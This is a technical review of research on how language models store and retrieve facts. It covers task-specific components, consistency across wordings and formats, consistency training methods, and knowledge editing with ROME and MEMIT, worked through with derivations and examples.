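These averages cover all five relations in the three smaller models. A mask that did nothing would score 0.33, so the scores for verification and for choosing the wrong option are close to failure. They are probably low mostly because the masks left their targets intact, rather than because they caused damage elsewhere. We would expect this if verification shares most of its components with other tasks, because the specificity term discourages a mask from switching off shared components. The evidence for separate storage is therefore much stronger for generation tasks than for verification.

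### What the search leaves out

The training rewards masks for being specific to one fact on one task, and the main finding is that the masks have this specificity. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the effects on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This is a good answer to the worry that the masks fit accidents of the training prompts, but it doesn't address what the search leaves out. Suppose one group of neurons supports (France, capital, Paris) on every task. Switching it off would damage the other tasks, so the specificity term would keep it out of every mask. The model could therefore have a large shared record of the fact as well as small task-specific parts, and the masks would contain only the task-specific parts.

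The low overlap between masks has the same problem. When the researchers allowed masks to share components, the masks for two tasks had only about 5% of their neurons in common, as a share of all the neurons in either mask, compared with 0.4% for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. But the training still included the specificity term, which penalizes shared components.

Two more experiments would help test whether each task has its own store of a fact. One would train masks to remove a fact from every task at once while sparing other facts. If small masks could do this, the model would have shared parts as well as task-specific ones. The other would split the wordings of a single task into two arbitrary groups and train a mask to remove a fact from one group but not the other. If that worked as well as separating tasks does, the original result would reflect the flexibility of the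 search more than a difference between tasks.

Work on very small networks gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a subset of components can meet strict criteria without being the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and checked every possible subnetwork, which is impossible in a language model. They found many different subnetworks that each reproduced the whole network's behavior perfectly.

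### Redundant copies

A model might also store a fact several times without tying any copy to a task. Bayazit and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They trained masks to remove small groups of related facts and repeated the training from different random starting points. When the masks covered individual weights, two masks for the same facts shared only 3% to 4% of their weights. The facts and prompts were the same each time, so low overlap does not by itself show that two masks serve different purposes.

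Neuron masks, which are closer to what Elhelo and colleagues used, overlapped by 34% to 44%. The 5% overlap between tasks looks low by comparison. But Bayazit and colleagues used a much smaller model and groups of facts, and their neuron masks were larger and damaged other knowledge. A proper comparison would repeat the search for the same fact and task in OLMo-2 or Gemma 2 and measure the overlap.

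*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a stronger form of redundancy, in which separate sets of neurons hold the same fact and the model needs only one of them to be active. Such redundancy can't explain the results from OLMo-2 and Gemma 2. If any copy were enough for any task, switching one off would not affect accuracy, but accuracy on the target fell by up to 93%.

The evidence fits better with copies that add to one another. When Bayazit and colleagues switched off three weight masks for the same facts together, perplexity on those facts rose by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Switching off all three also did more damage elsewhere, but not nearly enough to account for the difference. If a fact has several partial copies and each task depends on some more than others,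 a search could find components that matter mostly for one task. Storage would then depend partly on the task, but each task wouldn't have its own separate store. Elhelo and colleagues say they don't know how many sets of components encode a fact on each task, and they suggest repeating the search while excluding the components already found.

### Separate routes to one record

Elhelo and colleagues argue against a simple version of another explanation, that different tasks use different routes to the same record. Switching off a route shared by all open questions would harm every fact on open questions, and switching off the shared record would harm the fact on every task. The masks did neither, so they must contain something specific to both the fact and the task. They add that a route this specific already encodes which fact it serves, so they see no important difference between a route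 and a store.

But neurons could be specific to one fact and one task without storing the answer. For example, some neurons might respond to "France" in an open question and activate a shared record containing "Paris". Switching them off would impair only answers to open questions about France's capital. They would also pass the sufficiency test, which removes the word "France" from the prompt, because restoring the signal for France would be enough to activate the shared record. The distinction matters in practice because changing "Paris" to "Lyon" in the shared record would change the answer on every task.

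A useful control would test whether the components that matter for open questions about France's capital also matter for open questions about its official language. If they do, they probably identify the country rather than store its capital. The experiments included such a control for the two-step questions, but not for the others.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that seem to work as shared access points. They looked for neurons that responded strongly and consistently to a name in phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". For 99% of 200 well-known names, the best candidate in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers. When they reversed and amplified the Obama neuron's activity, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score on facts about Donald Trump stayed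 at 0.996. They found a similarly selective effect for 131 of the 200 names.

They could also use these neurons to bring facts back. They replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the name present, this returned the right answer to the model's top five guesses 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they activated a neuron for a different name. The neuron for Barack Obama usually responded to misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded to the city's name in several languages.

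Some of these neurons identify more than one thing, such as one shared by Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The effects were also much weaker in most of the other six models, which included OLMo-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All the tests required the model to produce an answer, so it is unclear whether the same neurons matter for multiple choice or verification. If they do, the specificity term would have excluded them from the masks. Both studies would then be compatible with a model that identifies France in one place for every task and uses different components afterwards.

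### Neurons that depend on the wording

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, question whether even a single task has its own store. They studied knowledge neurons, which are the MLP neurons that contribute most to a right answer, in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts came from the paraphrases that Elazar and colleagues had collected. They identified the neurons separately for each wording and then measured how much the sets agreed:

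$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for any wording}}$$

Suppose three wordings give the sets of neurons {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8}. Eight neurons appear and only neuron 1 appears more than once, so the consistency is 1/8. In Llama 3 8B, three different ways of identifying the neurons all classed 77% of facts as inconsistent. These facts had an average consistency of 0.03, and even the facts classed as consistent averaged below 0.2. The proportion of inconsistent facts was 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. This proportion depends on where one sets the threshold.

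Chen and colleagues checked this by setting the weights of the identified neurons to zero. For inconsistent facts in GPT-2, erasing the neurons for one wording scored 0.50 on that wording but only 0.09 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.55 and 0.47. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings at once affected the other wordings of inconsistent facts, but it also tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. The researchers conclude that for most facts, knowledge neurons are tied to the query rather than to the fact.

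They also found that the attention heads help determine which neurons become active. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a prompt, that prompt's knowledge neurons became much less active, but the activity of the neurons for other wordings hardly changed. Each wording may lead the attention heads to bring different information to the MLP neurons.

All of these prompts set the same task, filling in a missing answer, so some of what Elhelo and colleagues attribute to the task could be a general sensitivity to the prompt. But wording can't explain their whole result. Their masks worked on wordings that the search had not used, and the search found different components for open questions and multiple-choice questions even though both used the same wordings.

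The methods probably explain much of the apparent conflict, because the neurons a method finds for a fact depend heavily on how many prompts it uses and whether it favors neurons that matter across them. Chen and colleagues ranked neurons for one prompt at a time, so neurons that react to an incidental word can make the list. Elhelo and colleagues optimized each mask over five wordings, which favors neurons that matter for all of them. A model can easily have both kinds. Bayazit and colleagues' weight masks for GPT-2 small support this explanation, since they also suppressed their facts in 20 wordings not used in training.

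### Switching off components during thinking

In their last experiment, Elhelo and colleagues tested whether thinking lets a model draw on components that it normally uses for other tasks. A model facing a multiple-choice question might first write "The capital of France is Paris" and then look for Paris among the options, thereby using what it had learned for generation tasks. They reused the masks and compared direct answers with answers after up to 200 tokens of thinking.

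The table shows the drop in Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the countries of landmarks, with ranges across the different tasks. For each fact, the second row uses the most damaging mask from the other tasks.

| Components switched off | Direct answering | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the task being tested | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for another task | at most 8% | 11–31% |

Thinking made the model less dependent on the components for the task it was doing and more dependent on those for other tasks. OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that thinking lets a model retrieve a fact in several ways, which may partly explain why thinking helps with recall.

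However, the specificity term trained the masks to avoid damaging direct answers on other tasks, but not answers that follow thinking. Small drops in direct answering are therefore expected, and a mask could do more harm when the model thinks first even if thinking did not draw on other tasks' components in any special way. Thinking also gives the model up to 200 more tokens in which a missing component can cause an error.

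The recovery in the first row could also be partly due to the change in prompt wording. The search selected components using prompts for direct answers, and knowledge neurons in Llama 3 8B vary a lot with wording, so some of these components may matter less when the prompt asks for reasoning. Replacing the thinking with meaningless padding of the same length, while keeping the components off, would show how much of the recovery depends on what the model writes.

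## Whether agreement is a reason to trust an answer

When a model gives matching answers to an open question and a multiple-choice one, the match is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, even if the model uses partly different components for each. All the components were trained on the same data, so a popular misconception in that data can affect every one of them.

A user who doesn't know the right answer can reword a question and treat agreement between the answers as evidence that they are true. A developer can train a model for consistency so that people who ask the same question in different words get the same answer. These aims can conflict, because a model that gives the same answer to every rewording does so even when the answer is wrong, and agreement then doesn't help the user tell which answers are true.

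### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a model answers any wording of a question correctly 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. If its answers to different wordings are independent, two wordings both produce the right answer 36% of the time and the same wrong answer 4% of the time, so 90% of matching answers are right.

At the other extreme, the model gives one fixed answer to each question, however it is worded. Its answers always match, so matching answers are right 60% of the time, the same as its overall accuracy. In an intermediate case, the model has a fixed wrong answer to 20% of questions and a 75% chance of answering each wording of the remaining questions correctly, with independent errors. Its overall accuracy is still 60%.

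| Errors | Two wordings agree | Right when two agree | Five wordings agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 90% | 8% | 99.9% |
| Half shared | 66% | 68% | 39% | 49% |
| All shared | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In the middle row, an answer that stays the same across five wordings is less likely to be right than an answer to a single wording, because the fixed errors never change with rewording and many right answers do. Real models usually give right answers more consistently than wrong ones, so this reversal is probably unusual, but it shows that agreement across more wordings isn't always better evidence.

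*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it under deterministic decoding and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Repeating the question can't expose such an error, but rewording it might if the error depends on the original wording.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a question has only one right answer and a model gives two different answers, at least one of them must be wrong.

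### Changing the text around a question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how well agreement predicts truth when the question stays the same but the text around it changes. They had GPT-4.1 write short sentences on the question's topic that neither supported nor contradicted the answer, and put a different one before the question each time. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. This avoids the main risk of paraphrasing, which is changing the question's meaning.

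They sampled 30 answers to each question without an added sentence and 30 with one. Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, compares the two sets. Apart from a correction for sample size, the formula for short answers is

$$C3 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2$$

where $p_a$ and $q_a$ are the shares of answer $a$ without and with the added sentences. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time and "Lyon" 10% without them, and splits evenly between the two with them, C3 is 1 − ½(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.84.

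Wu and colleagues compared C3 with agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the confidence the model stated when asked. The main experiment covered 16 models: three sizes of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, three sizes of Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion parameters), five Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models (1 to 405 billion parameters), and three Mistral models.

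They used two main measures of how well each score predicts accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, calculated over groups of questions with similar scores. It is zero if answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. AUROC is the probability that a question the model usually gets right has a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each cell in the table gives calibration error, then AUROC, averaged over the models.

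| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.166, 0.823 | 0.393, 0.792 | 0.411, 0.773 | 0.778, 0.490 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.160, 0.873 | 0.225, 0.858 | 0.249, 0.828 | 0.330, 0.496 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.189, 0.722 | 0.224, 0.643 | 0.271, 0.634 | 0.191, 0.542 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.338, 0.597 | 0.382, 0.577 | 0.406, 0.547 | 0.378, 0.496 |
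| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.072, 0.917 | 0.142, 0.861 | 0.157, 0.841 | 0.240, 0.532 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.110, 0.847 | 0.131, 0.812 | 0.165, 0.778 | 0.287, 0.528 |

The models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The paraphrasing figures are unreliable, so repeated sampling is the better comparison. On SVAMP, the calibration error for paraphrasing is exactly 0.015 higher than for repeated sampling in all 16 models, and the AUROC is exactly 0.020 lower. Separate experiments would almost never produce the same differences 16 times, and the HumanEval and SimpleQA results have similar patterns.

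C3 did better than repeated sampling on every benchmark, but its AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.079 higher. On SimpleQA, it cut the calibration error by more than half, while AUROC rose only from 0.792 to 0.823. Most models get most SimpleQA questions wrong, so a score that is lower for every answer will be better calibrated there without being much better at picking out the right answers. For four of the five GPT and Gemini models, repeated sampling had the higher AUROC on this benchmark.

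The formula can also give a high score to answers that never match. Suppose a model's answers are spread evenly over ten names without the added sentences and over ten other names with them. C3 is then 0.9, because each name's share is small and so are the squared differences. Scattered wrong guesses on SimpleQA should therefore get high scores, which makes the low calibration error hard to explain unless the models switched from one steady guess to another or the calculation included some further rescaling. Wu and colleagues also tried counting how often an answer from one set matches an answer from the other, which would give zero in the ten-name example. On SimpleQA this simpler score had a calibration error of 0.155 and an AUROC of 0.813, so the main finding doesn't depend on the formula.

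Agreement was least useful on the statistics questions, where C3's AUROC was only 0.597. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that the models consistently got wrong, and suggest that the models share misconceptions. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, and adding a sentence doesn't change the order of the options, so a model that tended to pick option A would look just as consistent. Shuffling the options would help separate the two explanations.

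### Answering by majority

A simple way to raise agreement is to ask a question in several wordings and return the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to 80% of the wordings of a question and the same wrong answer to the rest. A vote over nine random wordings is right 98% of the time. Two separate votes would differ about 4% of the time, compared with 32% for two single answers. But if the model gives the right answer to only 20% of wordings and the same wrong answer to the rest, the vote is wrong 98% of the time, because voting favors whichever answer is already more common.

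Faghih and colleagues found that taking the majority over paraphrases written by GPT-4.1 mini did little to improve accuracy. Across the 13 models, accuracy changed by −3.4 to +0.1 points on SimpleQA and by −4.2 to +3.4 points on TruthfulQA. These figures may understate the benefit of voting, because on factual questions the vote was over grades of "correct" or "incorrect". If two wordings produce the right answer and three produce different wrong ones, the majority grade is "incorrect", whereas a vote over the answers would pick the right one.

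Faghih and colleagues also had models write several paraphrases of each question, but instead of voting, the model gave one answer with all of them in view. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models got more questions right, often because they declined less. Qwen 3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% right and from 48.3% to 76.3% wrong. GPT-4.1 went from 39.4% to 41.8% right, while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%. GPT-4o, the exception, declined more and got fewer questions right, but the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 45% to 49%.

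The researchers report no consistency score for this method, so whether it makes answers agree more is unclear. The method needs no training and should work on any question that a model can paraphrase. But the task is the same in every paraphrase, so neither this method nor voting deals directly with a model that writes one answer and picks another from a list.

### Training a model to accept what it writes

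Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to close that gap in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They had Alpaca-30B, an open model of that time, write one correct and one misleading answer to each question from the quiz collection TriviaQA. The same model then saw both answers in random order and chose between them. If it chose the one it had written as correct, they kept the example, without checking whether the answers were true. They trained the model on the kept examples, used the trained model to produce new ones, and repeated the process for three rounds.

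Consistency on quiz questions rose from 79.9% to 96.4%. The accuracy of the answers the model wrote barely moved, from 66.3% to 67.5%, while the accuracy of its choices rose from 65.4% to 69.6%. Training on all the examples without filtering left written answers slightly more accurate, at 68.4%. After the consistency training, the model must have written a wrong answer and then endorsed it on at least 29% of questions, since it was consistent on 96.4% and right on only 67.5%. Before, the minimum was 14%. (The scoring required an exact match, which can mark some right answers wrong.)

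The filter was weak because agreement was only weak evidence that an answer was right. Li and colleagues report that consistent answers were only about 10 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones. Training then removed most of the value of this evidence. When 96.4% of answers pass the filter and 67.5% of all answers are right, at most 70% of the passing answers can be right, so passing raises an answer's expected accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

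The gain in consistency carried over to Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions, where consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1%. The questions were new, but the model was still doing the same pair of tasks as in training. The other tests of transfer, such as rewriting text in styles not included in training, also stayed close to the training tasks.

### Matching the order of answers

A model can accept its favorite answer and still judge the others inconsistently. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compared generation and verification over a whole range of candidate answers. For a subject $z$ and a candidate $y$, they used the log-odds of writing the candidate and of accepting it:

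$$l_G = \log\frac{p(y \mid z)}{1 - p(y \mid z)}, \qquad l_V = \log\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid z, y)}{p(\text{no} \mid z, y)}$$

In practice, $p(y \mid z)$ is the probability of the candidate's first token. The gap between the tasks is small if $l_G$ and $l_V$ are highly correlated.

A low correlation isn't always a fault, though. Gemma 2 2B classified a poodle as a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". "Dog" is a reasonable completion there and is also true.

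The training takes two candidates, $w$ and $l$, where the original model is clearly more likely to write $w$. It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log p(\text{yes} \mid w) - \log p(\text{yes} \mid l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training reacts to differences. Suppose the model accepts $w$ with probability 0.5 and $l$ with probability 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.96. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be 0.49. The loss depends only on the ratio between them, so it doesn't prevent both from falling.

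Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and two versions of Llama 3.2 3B on statements about categories (such as the one about poodles), synonyms, missing last words and TriviaQA questions. The correlation rose by 0.318 on average. The table shows two of the results for Gemma 2 2B, with the correlation calculated over true answers only. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on.

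| Measure | Categories, before | Categories, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.548 | 0.875 | 0.194 | 0.568 |
| Average reciprocal rank | 0.194 | 0.221 | 0.528 | 0.096 |

On TriviaQA, the training nearly tripled the correlation but severely damaged the model's ability to generate correct answers. The share of correct answers that it accepted also fell, from 63.7% to 39.8%. The Llama models improved their correlation on TriviaQA with little loss in the accuracy of their generated answers, so the training does not always cause this damage.

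Training on categories raised the correlation on TriviaQA by 0.197 in Gemma and 0.119 in the base version of Llama, but training on TriviaQA lowered Gemma's correlation on categories by 0.203 and left Llama's almost unchanged. The gains on categories persisted with three new prompt wordings, for which training raised the correlation over all candidates by 0.12 to 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the original wording.

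RankAlign can also make a model consistently wrong, because it treats the order in which the model would write the candidates as the correct order. If a model's judgments rank answers better than generation does, as in Gekhman and colleagues' tests, RankAlign would replace the better ranking with the worse one. Rodriguez and colleagues also trained generation to follow judgment. On TriviaQA, this raised Gemma's correlation only to 0.299 and still cut its reciprocal rank to 0.170.

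### Training on paraphrases

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. Each model learned to restate a multiple-choice question in its own words, confirm that the same option was still correct, and answer with a short justification. The questions came from four existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded every question, for three versions including the original, and Choi shuffled the options in eight ways.

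For each question, he calculated a model's accuracy on each version and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. His score, XParaCon, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so a rise of 1 means the average has halved. The table converts the scores back to average standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Spread, before | Spread, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
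|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 22.0 | 16.2 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 15.8 | 13.8 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 13.9 | 13.2 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 26.4 | 20.1 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 15.1 | 16.3 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, mathematics | 4.5 | 3.5 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Llama's mathematics results are the clearest case of a model becoming more consistent but less accurate. Mistral became less consistent and more accurate in mathematics. A model that gets every version of a question wrong has a spread of zero, the best possible score. This helps explain why Mistral started with a smaller spread than Llama in mathematics even though it was less than half as accurate.

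Some of Llama's improvement is probably an artifact of how Choi chose the questions. Choi kept only those on which Llama 3.1 8B had been reliable in one or two of the three versions. Almost any change to the model, even a useless one, would tend to make it look more consistent on these questions. The trained models also got a prompt that asked for a paraphrase, while the original models did not. Giving the original models the same prompt would show how much of the gain came from training. Choi tested only multiple-choice questions from the same benchmarks, so there is no evidence that the effect carries over to open-ended questions.

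Training a model to give consistent answers can improve accuracy when its errors vary with the wording of the question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trained a model that looks up documents before answering, rewarding it for giving similar answers to paraphrases of a question. Training for consistency alone made its answers to TriviaQA questions more accurate than the ordinary system's. The paper argues that a made-up answer is unlikely to recur across different wordings and different documents. This is more plausible for a system that looks things up than for one that answers from memory, since an error in memory can recur in every wording.

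Training for accuracy doesn't reliably improve both agreement and accuracy either. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and Llama 3.2 3B on medical calculations, then gave their written reasoning to five other models. The five models agreed with each other more after the training in both cases, but their accuracy rose with Llama's reasoning and stayed flat with DeepSeek's.

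### What a test in one format can certify

A consistency test covers a particular task, set of wordings and way of obtaining answers. Even within those limits, a few matching answers are weak evidence that other wordings would produce the same answer. If one in five possible wordings would change a model's answer, the answers to five random wordings would still all agree 33% of the time. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten wordings would change the answer, one would need 29 wordings that all produce the same answer. Both calculations assume that the wordings are a fair sample of what users would type, and paraphrases written by a single model may not be.

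Agreement across many wordings of a question in one task doesn't guarantee the same answer in another task. A model could pick the same option in every version of a RoParQ question and write something else when asked openly. The test that Li and colleagues used covers writing an answer and choosing between two answers, but not judging a statement on its own.

Establishing that answers are true requires checking them against an outside source. C3's results suggest that once this has been done for a sample of questions, agreement can help estimate accuracy on similar unchecked questions. The estimate holds for the model and format in the sample, and anyone who later trains the model to be more consistent needs to measure it again.

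## How an edit is written into a model

Knowledge editing aims to change one chosen fact in a trained model and leave everything else as it was, whereas training a model for consistency changes its answers in general. A developer might edit a model when a company appoints a new chief executive, because retraining a large model to update one fact is too expensive.

Suppose an engineer edits a model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Lyon". Researchers usually judge such an edit by three measures:

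- Edit success: the edited prompt now gives "Lyon".
- Generality: paraphrases, such as "Which city is the capital of France?", give "Lyon" too.
- Locality: unrelated prompts, such as one about the capital of Spain, give the same answers as before.

Many papers call edit success "efficacy" or "reliability" and call locality "specificity". Some also define generality more broadly. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes questions whose answers follow logically from the edited fact.

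The scoring can be lenient. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a widely used set of 21,919 false facts for testing editors. An edit that changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris succeeds if the model then gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle". A model that gives Paris 3% and Seattle 2% passes, even if it would write something else. Unedited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) already scores 22% on this measure. The locality test uses similar subjects that share the original answer, such as other places in Seattle, because a careless edit is most likely to change the model's answers about those.

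### Causal tracing

The best-known editing methods are called locate-then-edit. They look for the part of the network that recalls a fact, then change the parameters there. Meng and colleagues looked for that part using causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt.

In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector it computes. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carries information important to the answer.

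They averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could produce. Noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the top layers helped a lot, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. But restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, also recovered 8.7 of the lost 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs.

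Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention heads in higher layers then copy this information to the end of the prompt. Restoring one layer's MLP output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time, which limits how precisely the method can pinpoint a layer. The important token is also sometimes an earlier one, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

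### A layer as a store of keys and values

Let $k$ be the list of neuron activities in an MLP and $W$ the second of its two matrices, so the MLP's output is $v = Wk$. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the editor that Meng and colleagues built, treats $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as a value that holds information about it. (These are not the keys and values of attention heads.)

A matrix can store pairs of keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns exactly $v_i$ for key $k_i$, because the other terms are zero. If the keys overlap, the matrix may return only approximate values. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this picture to describe what editors write in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*. They caution that it isn't a complete account of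 how models recall facts, and that the edited layer may not be where the fact was stored.

To edit a fact, ROME needs the subject's key and a new value. To get the key, it runs the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random texts, then averages the neuron activities at the name's last token. The averaging is necessary because the words before a name affect these activities.

The new value has to be found by trial and adjustment. ROME replaces the MLP's output at the subject's last token with an adjustable vector $z$, and uses gradient descent to minimize

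$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

$o^*$ is the new answer, $p$ is the prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random texts, and $P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place. The first term makes the new answer probable. The second penalizes changes in how the model continues $p'$ (here, "Space Needle is a"), so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The model's parameters stay fixed during this step. The best $z$ becomes the target value $v_*$. It only has to make the rest of the network output "Paris", so it need not resemble what the model would have learned from reading that the Space Needle is in Paris.

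### The rank-one update

ROME now has to change $W$ so that the key $k_*$ returns $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ and $V$ be the existing keys and values. ROME assumes that training made $W$ the best least-squares fit to them, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should minimize the same error subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the function to minimize is

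$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for the old matrix and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$, so $\hat{W} = W + \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$. Multiplying by $k_*$ and using the constraint gives $\Lambda$. If $r = v_* - Wk_*$ is the change needed at the edited key, the result is

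$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{r\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The keys a model stored in training are unknown, so ROME estimates $C$, the uncentered covariance of the keys, from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can only ever add multiples of the single vector $r$. For any key $k$, the multiple is

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

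This is 1 for the edited key. For other prompts, it gives the share of the edit that reaches them.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two neurons and two outputs, where $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix. The subject's key is $(1, 0)$ and the new value is $(0, 1)$. The layer currently returns $(1, 0)$ for this key, so the change needed is $r = (0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. The edited matrix is

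$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and it returns $(0, 1)$ for the key $(1, 0)$, as intended.

Suppose another prompt has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The layer returned $(0.6, 0.8)$ for this key before the edit and returns $(0, 1.4)$ after it. The difference is $(-0.6, 0.6)$, which is 0.6 times the change at the edited key.

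This prompt should get the whole change if it is a paraphrase and none of it if it is about another subject, but the formula gives 0.6 in both cases. Generality and locality therefore depend on whether the model already assigns similar keys to paraphrases and different keys to other subjects.

The share also depends on the covariance $C$. If the two neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, so that both off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5, the share for $(0.6, 0.8)$ falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The update then has less effect along the direction that many other keys share, which protects those keys but also weakens the edit for a paraphrase whose key lies in that direction.

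Verma and colleagues measured this share in Llama 3.1 8B for facts edited in English and queried in other languages. It peaked at about 0.4 for German, near layer 12, and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. A partial change can still be enough, because the later layers determine which answer ranks higher. After ROME edits at layer 20, the new answer ranked above the old one in 83% of German prompts and 76% of English ones on one of their two datasets.

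### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts together, and tested it on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). MEMIT doesn't force each new key to return exactly its new value. It minimizes the total squared error over the old pairs $(K_0, V_0)$ and the new ones $(K_1, V_1)$:

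$$\|\hat{W}K_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

With $\hat{W} = W + \Delta$, the minimum satisfies

$$(W + \Delta)(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + V_1K_1^\top$$

The old matrix already satisfies $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$. Subtracting that, and writing $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the changes needed and $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$, gives

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

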